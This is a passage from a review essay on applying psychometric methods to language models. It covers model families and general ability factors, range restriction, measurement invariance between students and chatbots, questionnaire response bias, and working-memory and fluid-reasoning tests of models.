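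Yax and colleagues then used these similarities to predict benchmark scores for families they had left out of the fitting. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average across all models, and at 0.64 within single families. So models that write alike also tend to score alike, even when their family names differ. Size may explain some of this, if large models tend to write like other large models.

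Later measures support the same conclusion. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree from differences in models' behaviour, without using release dates, and the tree generally put older families before newer ones. Tieman and Markou measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, which picks up shared patterns in how the models write. Among 38 models, pairs with less in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten sets of benchmarks. The relation was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Each model appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so Tieman and Markou avoided a version of Galton's problem by resampling models instead of pairs to calculate their margins of error.

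### Agreement depends on the rest of the sample

Taking one model from each developer may not make the examinees independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, each from a different company, on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated 0.74 to 0.82. But these correlations exaggerate how dependent the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even those working independently.

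Earlier studies found that language models agree far more than their accuracy would predict. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026) also adjusted for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The adjustment depends on which models are in the sample, because researchers can estimate a question's difficulty only from those models. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed hardly correlated after the adjustment for difficulty. As the researchers added other companies' models, the same OpenAI models began to look correlated. Suppose all of OpenAI's models fail the same 50 questions. The questions will look hard if the sample contains only those models, but if most other models in the sample answer them correctly, the failures will look like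 a weakness that OpenAI's models share.

Factor analysis also cannot detect a weakness that every model in the sample shares. A factor missing among the descendants of one base model might therefore appear when the sample includes other families.

### Frontier models, base models and restricted range

Researchers also have to decide how wide a range of ability to include. If they study only the frontier (the most capable models), the scores vary less and the correlations shrink. Psychologists call this range restriction. It also occurs in human research, for example when all the participants are students at a selective university. If researchers select examinees on one of two tests, and the relation between the tests is a straight line with even scatter, then

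restricted correlation = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full population, and u is the standard deviation of the first test among the selected examinees divided by its standard deviation in the full population. If the full correlation is 0.73, it falls to 0.47 when selection halves the standard deviation and to 0.31 when only 30% of the standard deviation remains, even though the models' abilities haven't changed.

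Selecting models on their total score has a stronger effect, and can even make the correlation negative. Turkel and colleagues' five best models each solved between 50.6% and 51.7% of the 84 tasks, but not the same ones. There were 27 tasks that all five solved and 58 that at least one solved. If the five had differed only by luck, those numbers would have been about 37 and 47. Their scores differed by 5.0 points on the 59 tasks that required writing scripts and by 12.5 points on the 25 that required changing a scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 models on scripts and eighth on scenes, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on scenes and fifth on scripts.

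The apparent trade-off between scripts and scenes among these five models is mostly a result of looking at models with equal totals, so it is weak evidence that the two demand competing abilities. If several models have exactly the same total, a model that does better on one part must do worse on the other. With 59 script tasks and 25 scene tasks, the spread on scripts would then be 25/59, or 0.42, of the spread on scenes, and the actual ratio is 0.40.

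Saturated tests restrict the range too. Every model failed the same six of the 84 tasks and solved the same four on every attempt, so those ten can't distinguish between models. In a wide sample, though, hardly any test suits every model. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the median score was 9% on GSM8K and 82% on HellaSwag.

Which models count as "frontier" also depends on how they are ranked. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of by their leaderboard average, only one model from the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of the top tenth did. Two researchers studying "the best 40 models" could therefore be studying almost entirely different models.

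Mixing base models with instruction-tuned ones can also create correlations. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, instruction tuning had an effect of +1.82 on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and −1.03 on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. For models without instruction tuning, the effects were −0.86 and +0.70. These two factors will therefore tend to correlate negatively in a sample that contains both kinds of model. This may be why Federiakin found a slightly negative correlation between IFEval and a test of multi-step reasoning. That correlation might disappear if the sample included only instruction-tuned models.

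Human testing offers some guidance on which models to include. Psychologists compare people of similar age but do not limit their samples to the most able, and Ilić and Gignac note that human *g* appears at all levels of ability. A general factor in models would be more like human *g* if it also appeared within narrower bands of ability, after correction for restricted range, than if it appeared only in samples that mixed very weak models with very strong ones.

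### People or species

Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have reported general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. Like human *g*, these factors concern differences between individuals of one species. A correlation between abilities across species doesn't imply the same correlation within a species. If chimpanzees do better than lemurs on tests of both memory and tool use, the two abilities will correlate across those species, but a chimpanzee with an unusually good memory is not necessarily better with tools than other chimpanzees.

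Correlations across language models are probably closer to correlations across species than to correlations across people. People have brains of broadly similar size and design, whereas the largest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample had over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Models also differ in design and training data. Yax and colleagues' method fits this view because it treats each model as a population and the texts it could produce as the individuals.

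Descendants of one base model are more like members of the same species, since they share a design and starting weights. The correlation within families is therefore the better counterpart of a correlation across people. The match is imperfect because people already differ at birth, whereas a base model's descendants differ only in what developers later did to them.

The comparison with species also has limits. A species' ancestors are usually extinct, but Mistral 7B can be in the same sample as its own descendants. A merged model can have several parents from different branches, which is rare among animals.

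### Ways to define the population

One option is a fixed reference set, a published list of models with rules for what belongs on it. Researchers could then compare correlations from different studies, because the examinees would be the same. The results would describe only that set. *GYROval* acknowledges a similar limit when it says its panel of 20 models is not a random sample. The set would also age quickly and need a new edition every year or so.

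Another option is to sample one model per family. Linguists have sampled languages this way for decades, and Macklin-Cordes and Round argue that it never achieves full independence. One well-known sample of 50 languages, with at most one from each major family, included three African languages that may be distantly related. Stricter rules leave too few languages for statistical analysis. Both problems arise with language models, because training data overlaps across families and there are few families. Choosing one model per family also discards all evidence about correlations within families, which is the evidence most comparable with human data.

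Hierarchical models keep all the data. They split each language model's score into a part shared with its family and a part specific to that language model, and estimate a separate correlation for each part. A phylogenetic model uses a full family tree, so a language model's parent counts as a closer relative than a distant cousin. In Jäger's work on languages, using the tree gave a more precise estimate. Languages with more prefixes also tend to use prepositions, but the hierarchical estimate was too uncertain to show whether this held within families, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. The phylogenetic model estimated the correlation at 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62.

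For claims about the structure of abilities, a hierarchical model fitted to a fixed reference set looks like the best choice. It would show whether a general factor exists within families, between them, or both. The estimate between families would still be imprecise, because adding more descendants of Llama does not increase the number of families. Phylogenetic models will be harder to apply, because the lineage trees they rely on are unreliable. For example, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no ancestor is missing and that each model has exactly one parent, which is not true of merged models.

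Some questions can be answered without a population of models. Turkel and colleagues compared repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. On tasks that involved only changing a scene, models succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often when they inspected all the relevant objects before acting on them than when they inspected none. Neither ancestry nor model size can explain that difference, because both stay the same across a model's attempts. The same approach could show whether two skills vary together across one model's attempts, but not whether models that are better at one skill are better at the other.

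## Whether the same test items work alike for humans and models

Even with a well-chosen population of models, any comparison with people assumes measurement invariance, which means that people and models of equal ability have the same distribution of scores. If this assumption is false, a person and a model with the same score may differ in ability.

### An example with two items

Sühr and colleagues start from the standard equation for the score X on one item:

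X = a + b × ability + error

The intercept a is the average score of an examinee whose ability is 0. The loading b is the amount by which the score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose a test has two items, each marked from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and the average scores are:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 + 0.2 × ability | 0.5 + 0.2 × ability | 1.0 + 0.4 × ability |
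| Models | 0.5 + 0.2 × ability | 0.9 + 0.02 × ability | 1.4 + 0.22 × ability |

Perhaps the second item was in the models' training text, so nearly all of them get it right. A model of ability 0 then totals 1.4. A scoring key based on people converts 1.4 to an ability of 1, because 1.0 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. The error is larger for weak models than for strong ones. The key assigns an ability of 0.45 to a model whose true ability is −1, and 1.55 to a model whose true ability is 1, so a real gap of 2 units shrinks to 1.1.

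The correlation between the items also differs between people and models. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and the error on each item has a standard deviation of 0.2, the two items correlate 0.50 in people and 0.07 in models. A factor analysis of the models' scores would suggest that item 2 is almost unrelated to the ability, which is true for models but not for people.

Psychologists distinguish several forms of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

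| Form | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The general layout of the abilities |
| Metric | The loadings | Differences and correlations between examinees |
| Strong | The intercepts | Average levels of ability |
| Strict | The spread of the errors | How precisely the items measure each group |

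Claiming that models have a human level of some ability requires strong invariance, while claiming that their abilities have a human structure requires at least configural invariance, and metric invariance if the loadings are supposed to match. Item 2 violates both metric and strong invariance.

A test of invariance can find an item that is out of line with the others, but not an advantage that affects every item equally, such as having seen the whole test during training. Suppose both intercepts were 0.2 higher for models and nothing else differed. Each item would then average 0.7 + 0.2 × ability, which equals 0.5 + 0.2 × (ability + 1), so the data would look exactly as if models were one unit more able.

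### Whether the same items are hard

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) directly compared humans and chatbots on two ability tests. One was a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, each took both tests 20 times.

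On the chemistry test, students got 71% of the items right on average and chatbots 76%, but they found different items hard. Four of the items show how large the differences were:

| What the item required | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying oxidation and reduction | 37.4% | 80.2% |
| Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Interpreting particle diagrams of solutions | 91.8% | 47.9% |
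| Relating gas volumes to amounts of substance | 78.3% | 36.5% |

Across all 22 items, the published percentages for students and chatbots correlate at −0.07. An item's difficulty for students therefore did not predict its difficulty for these chatbots. With so few items, the 95% interval is wide (−0.48 to 0.36), and a moderate positive relation is still possible.

Other studies suggest somewhat more agreement. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews research that uses language models as stand-ins for students. It concludes that models can partly reproduce the order of items from easy to hard, but not their absolute difficulty. In one example, the typical error was 1.90 for items whose difficulty ranged from −2 to 2. If the items were spread evenly over that range, giving every item the middle value would have produced a smaller error, about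 1.15. In another example, ten models underestimated the difficulty of items on a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models on three school subjects and found none reliable enough to replace students in trials of new questions. A model could fall short of that demanding standard even if many of the same items were hard for it and for students. The chemistry test may also make agreement unusually unlikely, since several of its items depend on diagrams.

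Models are not very good at judging what students find hard either. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1 did best on a reading and writing test, where its labels had a weighted agreement of 0.578 with the real difficulty levels (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). All the models had trouble recognising hard items, and the more capable GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The study measured the models' judgement rather than their performance, so it is only indirect evidence about which items they get wrong.

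### Comparing examinees of equal ability

*Checking Equity*, a tutorial for test developers, points out that two groups can have different total scores even if no item is biased, since one group may know more. Psychologists therefore look for differential item functioning, which occurs when equally able examinees from two groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.

As their measure of ability, Zeinfeld and colleagues used the number of other items that an examinee got right. They then fitted this equation to each item:

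log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the score on the other items, and G is 0 for a human and 1 for a chatbot. If β₃ is zero, the gap β₂ is the same at every level of ability, much like a difference in intercepts. With β₂ = 1.1, for example, a chatbot would have a 75% chance of answering an item correctly when an equally able student had a 50% chance. If β₃ is not zero, the gap grows or shrinks with ability, like a difference in loadings.

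The researchers flagged an item if the difference was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items. Half of the flagged items favoured chatbots and half favoured humans. Some balance is inevitable, because a chatbot with the same total score as a student can do better on some items only by doing worse on others. The results therefore describe relative strengths, and chatbots may still do well on an item that "favours humans".

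A second method, which sorts examinees into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band, flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance exam items. Zeinfeld and colleagues considered it too noisy, partly because it often disagreed with the first method about which group had the advantage. But the second method flagged all twenty of the first method's items and gave the opposite direction every time. For example, it showed a chatbot advantage on the particle diagrams, where chatbots scored 47.9% and students 91.8%. The researchers most likely swapped the direction labels for the second method, in which case the two methods agree much better than the paper suggests.

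Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of 60 people, repeated the analysis 50 times, and counted how many items the methods flagged even though both groups were human. The regression method flagged no entrance exam items in any run. On the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three items, but these hardly correlated with the rest of the test even among students, and only one of them was among the ten flagged in the comparison with chatbots.

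The placebo test rules out ordinary chance but doesn't address the study's biggest weakness, which is that the chatbot group was only six chatbots answering repeatedly, while each placebo group had 60 different people. If one chatbot misreads a diagram the same way on all 20 attempts, the analysis counts 20 examinees with the same difficulty. A fairer placebo would pick six students and count each one 20 times. This would probably flag many items, because six students have many individual quirks. The study is good evidence that these six chatbots differ from students on particular items, but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

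Two chemistry experts examined the ten chemistry items and concluded that chatbots did well where a formal rule settles the answer, and where a common misconception misleads students, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Students did better with diagrams, implied meanings and long calculations. However, the experts knew which group each item favoured before they looked for reasons, and they did not examine any unflagged items for comparison. The point about long calculations is doubtful, because one of the items that favoured chatbots required keeping track of a solution's concentration over several steps. The point about diagrams is more convincing, because reading a picture is a separate ability that a chatbot could be bad at while knowing a lot of chemistry.

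### Whether items separate strong from weak examinees alike

An item's discrimination is how well it separates strong examinees from weak ones. It corresponds to the loading b in the item equation. For answers that are either right or wrong, a common model is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If an item has a discrimination of 2, an examinee whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and an examinee one unit below has a 12% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for distinguishing stronger examinees from weaker ones.

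In half of the twenty items that Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged, the gap between chatbots and students varied with ability, which suggests that these items discriminate differently among chatbots and students. But the chatbots' scores formed two clusters, older versions and newer ones, so the "weak" and "strong" chatbots were mostly two generations of the same three products. An item on which the newer versions had improved a lot would therefore seem to discriminate well.

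*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) studied how well reading comprehension items separate stronger from weaker students, a property called discrimination. Models' predictions of an item's discrimination matched the human values only weakly. The researchers also calculated discrimination from the models' own answers, by correlating success on each item with success on the rest. These values did correlate with the human ones, mainly because of differences between models. Telling a model to answer like a weaker or a stronger student contributed much less.

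This counts against using one model to simulate a classroom. However, items that separate good readers from poor ones also seem to separate strong models from weak ones to some extent. That is mildly encouraging evidence that human structure carries over, because the factor studies also rely on differences between models.

Different models tend to have difficulty with the same items. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 openly available models. Difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. However, the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of family and size, so each half contained close relatives of the models in the other. This correlation does not show that the same questions would be hard for an unrelated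 family.

Researchers also have difficulty saying what makes a question hard for models. Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question's text, including the number of reasoning steps, the rarity of its words and the use of negation. Together, these explained only 3.6% of the variance in difficulty. A small neural network that read the whole question and its answer options predicted about 13%. One of the nine features, the density of names of people, places and other entities, made science and mathematics questions harder but had no effect in other subjects. The study had no human answers, but if the sources of difficulty are this hard to identify, researchers can't tell just by reading a question whether it will work the same way for people and models.

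### Questionnaires as a contrast

The failure of invariance is much better documented for personality and attitude questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reported that models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as being introverted and being extraverted. Their answers also did not form the five factors found in people. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) found that the factors behind two personality questionnaires differed between people and three language models.

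Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain much of the failure. They gave 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 56 models. In their analysis, each answer reflects both a trait and a response bias, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the question. Comparing ordinary items ("I worry about things") with reversed ones ("I keep my cool") separates the two. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but someone with a bias towards agreeing agrees with both. Across respondents, therefore:

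covariance of the two averages = variance of the bias − variance of the trait

For neuroticism, the correlation (r) between the two averages was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. The bias's share of the variance is (1 + r) / 2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16% in people and from 81 to 90% in models. The most capable models were less biased but still answered less consistently than people.

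Response bias can make a bad measure look good. When all or nearly all the items of an instrument pointed in the same direction, the models' answers to different items correlated 0.61 on average, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. The correlation fell to roughly zero when about half the items were reversed.

Ability tests are less vulnerable to this. A model that always picks option B gets about a quarter of a balanced four-choice test right, and its bias helps on some items and hurts on others.

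A second lesson from questionnaires does apply to ability tests. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ(loading in people × loading in models) / √(Σ(loading in people)² × Σ(loading in models)²)

If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 in people but 0.4 and 0.8 in models, φ is still 0.80 despite the reversed order, because all the loadings are positive. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which had 37 models answer workplace surveys, compared φ with the value expected by chance. On a questionnaire about work engagement, the average φ between models and people was 0.859, but the average expected by chance was 0.764, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, the similarity was greater than expected by chance. Since scores on ability tests nearly always correlate positively, a high φ between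 models and people on those tests would also need to be compared with chance.

The questionnaire format may be part of the problem. Lin describes a study that inferred models' values from their free-form writing and found that those values were structured much like people's. But rewording the items is not always enough. *Personality Without Persons?* used items adapted to language models, and four of the five personality dimensions still merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

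The expected correlations between tests don't guarantee that the scores mean the same thing for models as for people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with each other much as theory predicts, but models with higher sexism or racism scores tended to show less of that bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods.

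### What a failure of invariance shows

Sühr and colleagues argue that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between humans and models. In either case, researchers should not interpret a model's score on the human scale.

But some of the items called flawed are harmless. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 items from American state tests of English and mathematics, looking for words associated with differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of students. Many of these words came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Two groups can be equally good at a subject overall and still differ on one topic within it. The chemistry diagrams may be a similar case, since reading diagrams is part of chemistry as schools teach it. A chatbot that fails on them lacks a skill the test is meant to cover, but its knowledge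 of chemistry is not necessarily different in kind from a student's.

A failure also doesn't show that models lack the ability. In the two-item example, item 1 works the same way for people and models, so a researcher who used only that item would estimate the models' ability correctly on average. Psychologists often use a similar approach, called partial invariance, keeping some items as fixed points of comparison and letting the rest differ between groups.

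It is hard to know which items to keep. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a widely used physics test, notes that this kind of analysis assumes the total score accurately measures ability. If one or two items out of 30 work differently for the two groups, the total barely changes. If nearly half do, as on the chemistry test, the total that researchers use to match people with chatbots is unreliable, and some of the flagged items may be the sound ones.

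### Human groups and small samples of models

This standard is arguably too strict, because invariance often fails between groups of people too. When one sample of students took the physics test before their course, one item functioned very differently for men and women, and four others showed small to moderate differences. Test developers revise or remove such items and keep using the test, without concluding that men and women have different kinds of understanding of physics.

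A few items that work differently across groups are no reason to reject a construct, but it matters how many do and by how much. On the physics test, the method flagged five items when comparing male and female students. When a version of it was used to compare students with chatbots, it flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items, against about one item per run or fewer in the placebo runs. The comparison between studies is rough because they used different cutoffs and very different samples, but the items seem to work much more differently between students and these chatbots than between male and female students.

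Researchers can also test far more people than independent models. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because it is unclear how to assemble a proper sample of language models. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for related cases need about 50 clusters. With only 11 to 20 models, tests meant to produce false alarms 5% of the time produce them 8 to 12% of the time.

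Small samples can also hide real differences. If two items correlate 0.30 in people and 0.50 in models, a standard test would miss the difference more often than not, even with 50 fully independent models. A study of a few dozen models that finds no violation of invariance has therefore not shown that the items work alike.

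## Tests of working memory and fluid reasoning

In people, working memory and fluid reasoning are separate but closely related abilities, which makes them a good test of whether the structure of human abilities carries over to language models. If it does, models that do well on working-memory tasks should also tend to be good at solving new problems. The test only works if the tasks measure the same abilities in models as in people, which is often doubtful for working memory.

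### The relation in people

Engle, Laughlin and colleagues (1999), in *Working Memory, Short-Term Memory, and General Fluid Intelligence*, gave 133 people six memory tasks. Three measured short-term memory, or simple storage, by having participants repeat lists, in the original order in two tasks and backwards in the third. In the other three, which measured working memory, participants memorised a list while also doing arithmetic, reading sentences or counting objects. A one-factor model of all six tasks fitted poorly (CFI 0.89, RMSEA 0.14), while a two-factor model fitted well (0.99 and 0.05). The two factors correlated 0.68.

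The study found that working memory, but not short-term memory, had a direct link to fluid reasoning. It measured fluid reasoning with two tests, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. After the researchers removed what the two kinds of memory had in common, the rest of working memory still correlated 0.49 with fluid reasoning, while the rest of short-term memory had no significant correlation with it.

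Engle and colleagues concluded that working memory and fluid reasoning both depend on limited attention, which people need to keep information active despite distractions. However, they did not measure attention directly, and in a footnote they call this conclusion "at best, an educated conjecture". The conclusion also fits badly with the near-zero correlations that Wilhelm and colleagues found between working memory and the ability to suppress misleading responses.

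Later research confirms the relation but does not establish its cause. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* cites a meta-analysis in which working memory correlated 0.48 with intelligence on average, and adds that correlations between latent factors are much higher. RIOT IQ's *What Is Working Memory*, a page from a commercial testing site, gives a correlation of 0.72 from a reanalysis of 14 datasets, which means the two abilities share about half their variance.

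One hypothesis for why working memory correlates with fluid reasoning in people is that reasoning problems require them to hold several pieces of information at once. Checking whether problems with more pieces correlate more strongly with working memory cannot test this hypothesis, because Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) showed by simulation that almost any pattern of correlations can occur even if it is true. Another candidate explanation, process overlap theory, attributes the correlation to shared executive processes. Researchers can look for the same correlation in language models, but there is no agreed mechanism to look for.

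### What a transformer has instead

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process a stretch of text called the context window. For each new piece of text it produces, the network gives every earlier piece a weight and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. This operation is called attention. A number from the start of a long prompt is therefore still available, exactly as written, when the model answers.

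Models can also write down intermediate results and read them back. A person multiplying 17 by 24 mentally has to remember 340 while working out 68, whereas a model that has written "17 × 20 = 340" still has the number in its context window.

Psychologists distinguish between maintaining information and manipulating it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* argues that the context window removes most limits on maintenance, but that manipulation could still be limited, because pieces of information can interfere with one another while a system is changing them. The usual human tasks therefore make different demands on models:

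| Task | Demand on people | Demand on a model that can see the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Holding digits in order | Copying a visible list |
| Backward digit span | Holding digits and reversing them | Reversing a visible list |
| *n*-back | Holding the last few items and replacing them | Finding the item *n* places back |
| Running totals | Holding numbers and updating them | Adding visible numbers |
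| Searching boxes for a token | Remembering which boxes are empty | Working out which boxes are empty from a record of moves |

### Digit span and *n*-back

People can repeat about seven digits forwards and five backwards. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available models from 2024 on lists of up to 50 digits. All six repeated the lists almost perfectly in the original order. In reverse order, the smaller models started to make more errors after 15 to 20 digits, which is still far beyond the human average.

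Forward span is useless for comparing models because they all score the same. Backward span scores do vary, but even in people the test may mostly measure storage rather than working memory. In the study by Engle and colleagues, it loaded 0.52 on the short-term memory factor and only 0.18 on the working memory factor.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that models had near-perfect scores on ten memory tasks, and that telling them to behave like human participants generally made little difference. Results were much more human-like when a system forced the model to work through a small, separate memory store. This suggests that the human pattern of forgetting depends on a limit that models do not have by default.

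The first claims that language models have a human-like limit on working memory came from the *n*-back task, in which the examinee sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT did worse as *n* rose, and interpreted this as a capacity limit like people's. But all the letters were still in the context window, so the model could not have lost them the way a person does.

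*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) offers a simpler explanation for low scores, which is that models may not follow the instructions consistently. Weak models made errors that fitted a different task, as if they were comparing each letter with the previous one, for example, instead of the one two places back. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and then drift into another as its errors accumulated.

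Transformers may also have a real limit. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, studied transformers on the *n*-back task and found that attention spread over more positions as *n* increased, which they suggest may cause the drop in performance. If so, the limit is in selecting the right letter from many visible ones, not in how much the model can hold. This loosely resembles the attention account of human working memory.

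### Running totals

Updating tasks require more of a model. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on problems like this one: Ana starts with 12 points, gains 6, gives 3 to Ben and loses 2. How many does she have? The models had to reply with a single number and had almost no room to write anything else.

On average, the models answered 84.9% of single-step arithmetic questions correctly, but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. With 100 updates, accuracy was 0.8%. When the researchers asked the models to write out their steps and gave them room to do so, accuracy on the three-to-seven-update problems rose to 88.0%.

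Part of the gap comes from the format. Under the strict rules, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 of the 60 problems, mainly because it often ran out of room before giving a number. With written steps, it solved all 60. Excluding the four models that ran out of room on most of the problems, the averages are about 39% under the strict rules and 85% with written steps, so writing steps still makes a very large difference.

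It is less clear that the task measures working memory. The answer is the starting number plus all the changes, in any order, and every number stays visible. A model could therefore add them up at the end without keeping a running total, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that final answers cannot show whether it did.

In one of their control tasks, some models seem to have had a different problem, which was difficulty ignoring irrelevant updates. The updates in this task affected only other people, so the model just had to repeat the starting number given in the prompt for the person in question. Nine of the models, all run on the researchers' own computers, gave a total of 95 single-number replies on the simplest version, and 86 were wrong.

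### Forgetting, and failing to use what is in view

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested both people and models, using adapted versions of three psychological tests:

- Spatial working memory: the examinee opens boxes one at a time to find a token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. The easy version has eight boxes and one token, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens.
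- Matrices: the examinee completes a three-by-three pattern in the style of Raven's test. The cells contain either pictures or strings of characters.
- Card sorting: the examinee sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning. This measures cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to a new rule.

The ten models all date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Eleven people did the box search and card sorting, and nine did the text matrices. The human result for the picture matrices comes from an earlier study.

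The score for the box search is:

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

Avoidable errors include reopening a box that the examinee knows is empty and opening one that can no longer hold a token. An examinee who finds all eight tokens in 20 valid guesses, with two such errors, scores 1 × 0.90 = 0.90.

A model retains nothing between requests, so the researchers sent it a full record of its moves at every turn. This removes the memory demand that makes the test hard for people. To measure how much this matters, the researchers had human participants take the test both with and without the record. Their average score was 0.900 without it and 0.981 with it, and they blamed most of their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened.

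The fairest comparison is therefore with people who could also see the record. These are the scores on the hard text version:

| Examinee | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.994 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.983 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 |
| People with the record | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 |
| People without the record | 0.838 |
| o4-mini | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.760 |
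| GLM 4.6V | 0.574 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.536 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. The lower half of this table supports this conclusion. Qwen3-VL, for example, made about 19 of its 80 guesses on boxes that could no longer contain a token, although the record showed this. But the conclusion does not fit the best five models, which used the record at least as well as people did.

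The researchers also rely on the picture versions, where the evidence is weaker. Six of the ten models scored below 0.05 even on the easy one. GLM 4.6V gave an unreadable answer on about 63 of its 64 turns, and Grok 4.1 Fast named a box that did not exist on about 51 of 64. Both failed before any manipulation of information could begin. (The paper counts such errors separately, as "grounding" failures.)

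GPT-5's difficulty with the hard picture version looked more like a reasoning problem. It scored 0.631 with the pictures alone and 0.989 when the researchers added text. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the text contained no new information, so GPT-5 must have had trouble using the information it already had. But if GPT-5 misread some of the pictures, the text did give it new information.

The researchers also gave eight of the models automatic notes that restated which boxes were still possible. On the hard text version, the average gain was not significant, but the four weakest models all improved, and GLM 4.5V rose from 0.536 to 0.851. We would expect this if their difficulty was working out the current state from a long record. The evidence is only suggestive, because each model had three runs, and the lowest scores in a small sample tend to rise on a second test even without help.

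In card sorting, the record helped people less (0.782 without it and 0.838 with it), because they still had to infer the rule, which the record never shows. Models also came closest to people on this test. In the earlier study by de Langis and colleagues, models that could not write out their reasoning sorted at most 44% of cards correctly, while people sorted 70 to 80% correctly.

GPT-5 did better than people on text matrices, but people did better than every model on picture matrices. On text matrices, people got 43% right when they chose from eight options and 44% when they wrote their own answer, while GPT-5 got 54% and 60.5%. On picture matrices, people got 81% and the models got between 10% and 49%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Haznitrama and colleagues say that both formats measure fluid reasoning because fluid reasoning by definition does not depend on the format. But the definition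 cannot establish that these tests measure it. For that, scores on the two formats would need to correlate strongly across examinees, and nine people and ten models are too few to show that they do.

### Human-like difficulty and the general factor

Haznitrama and colleagues also ranked ten versions of the box search and card sorting tests by how difficult they were for people and for each model. Only the rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were similar to the human ranking, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The median correlation between pairs of people was also 0.79. The researchers infer that these two models share some structure with human cognition.

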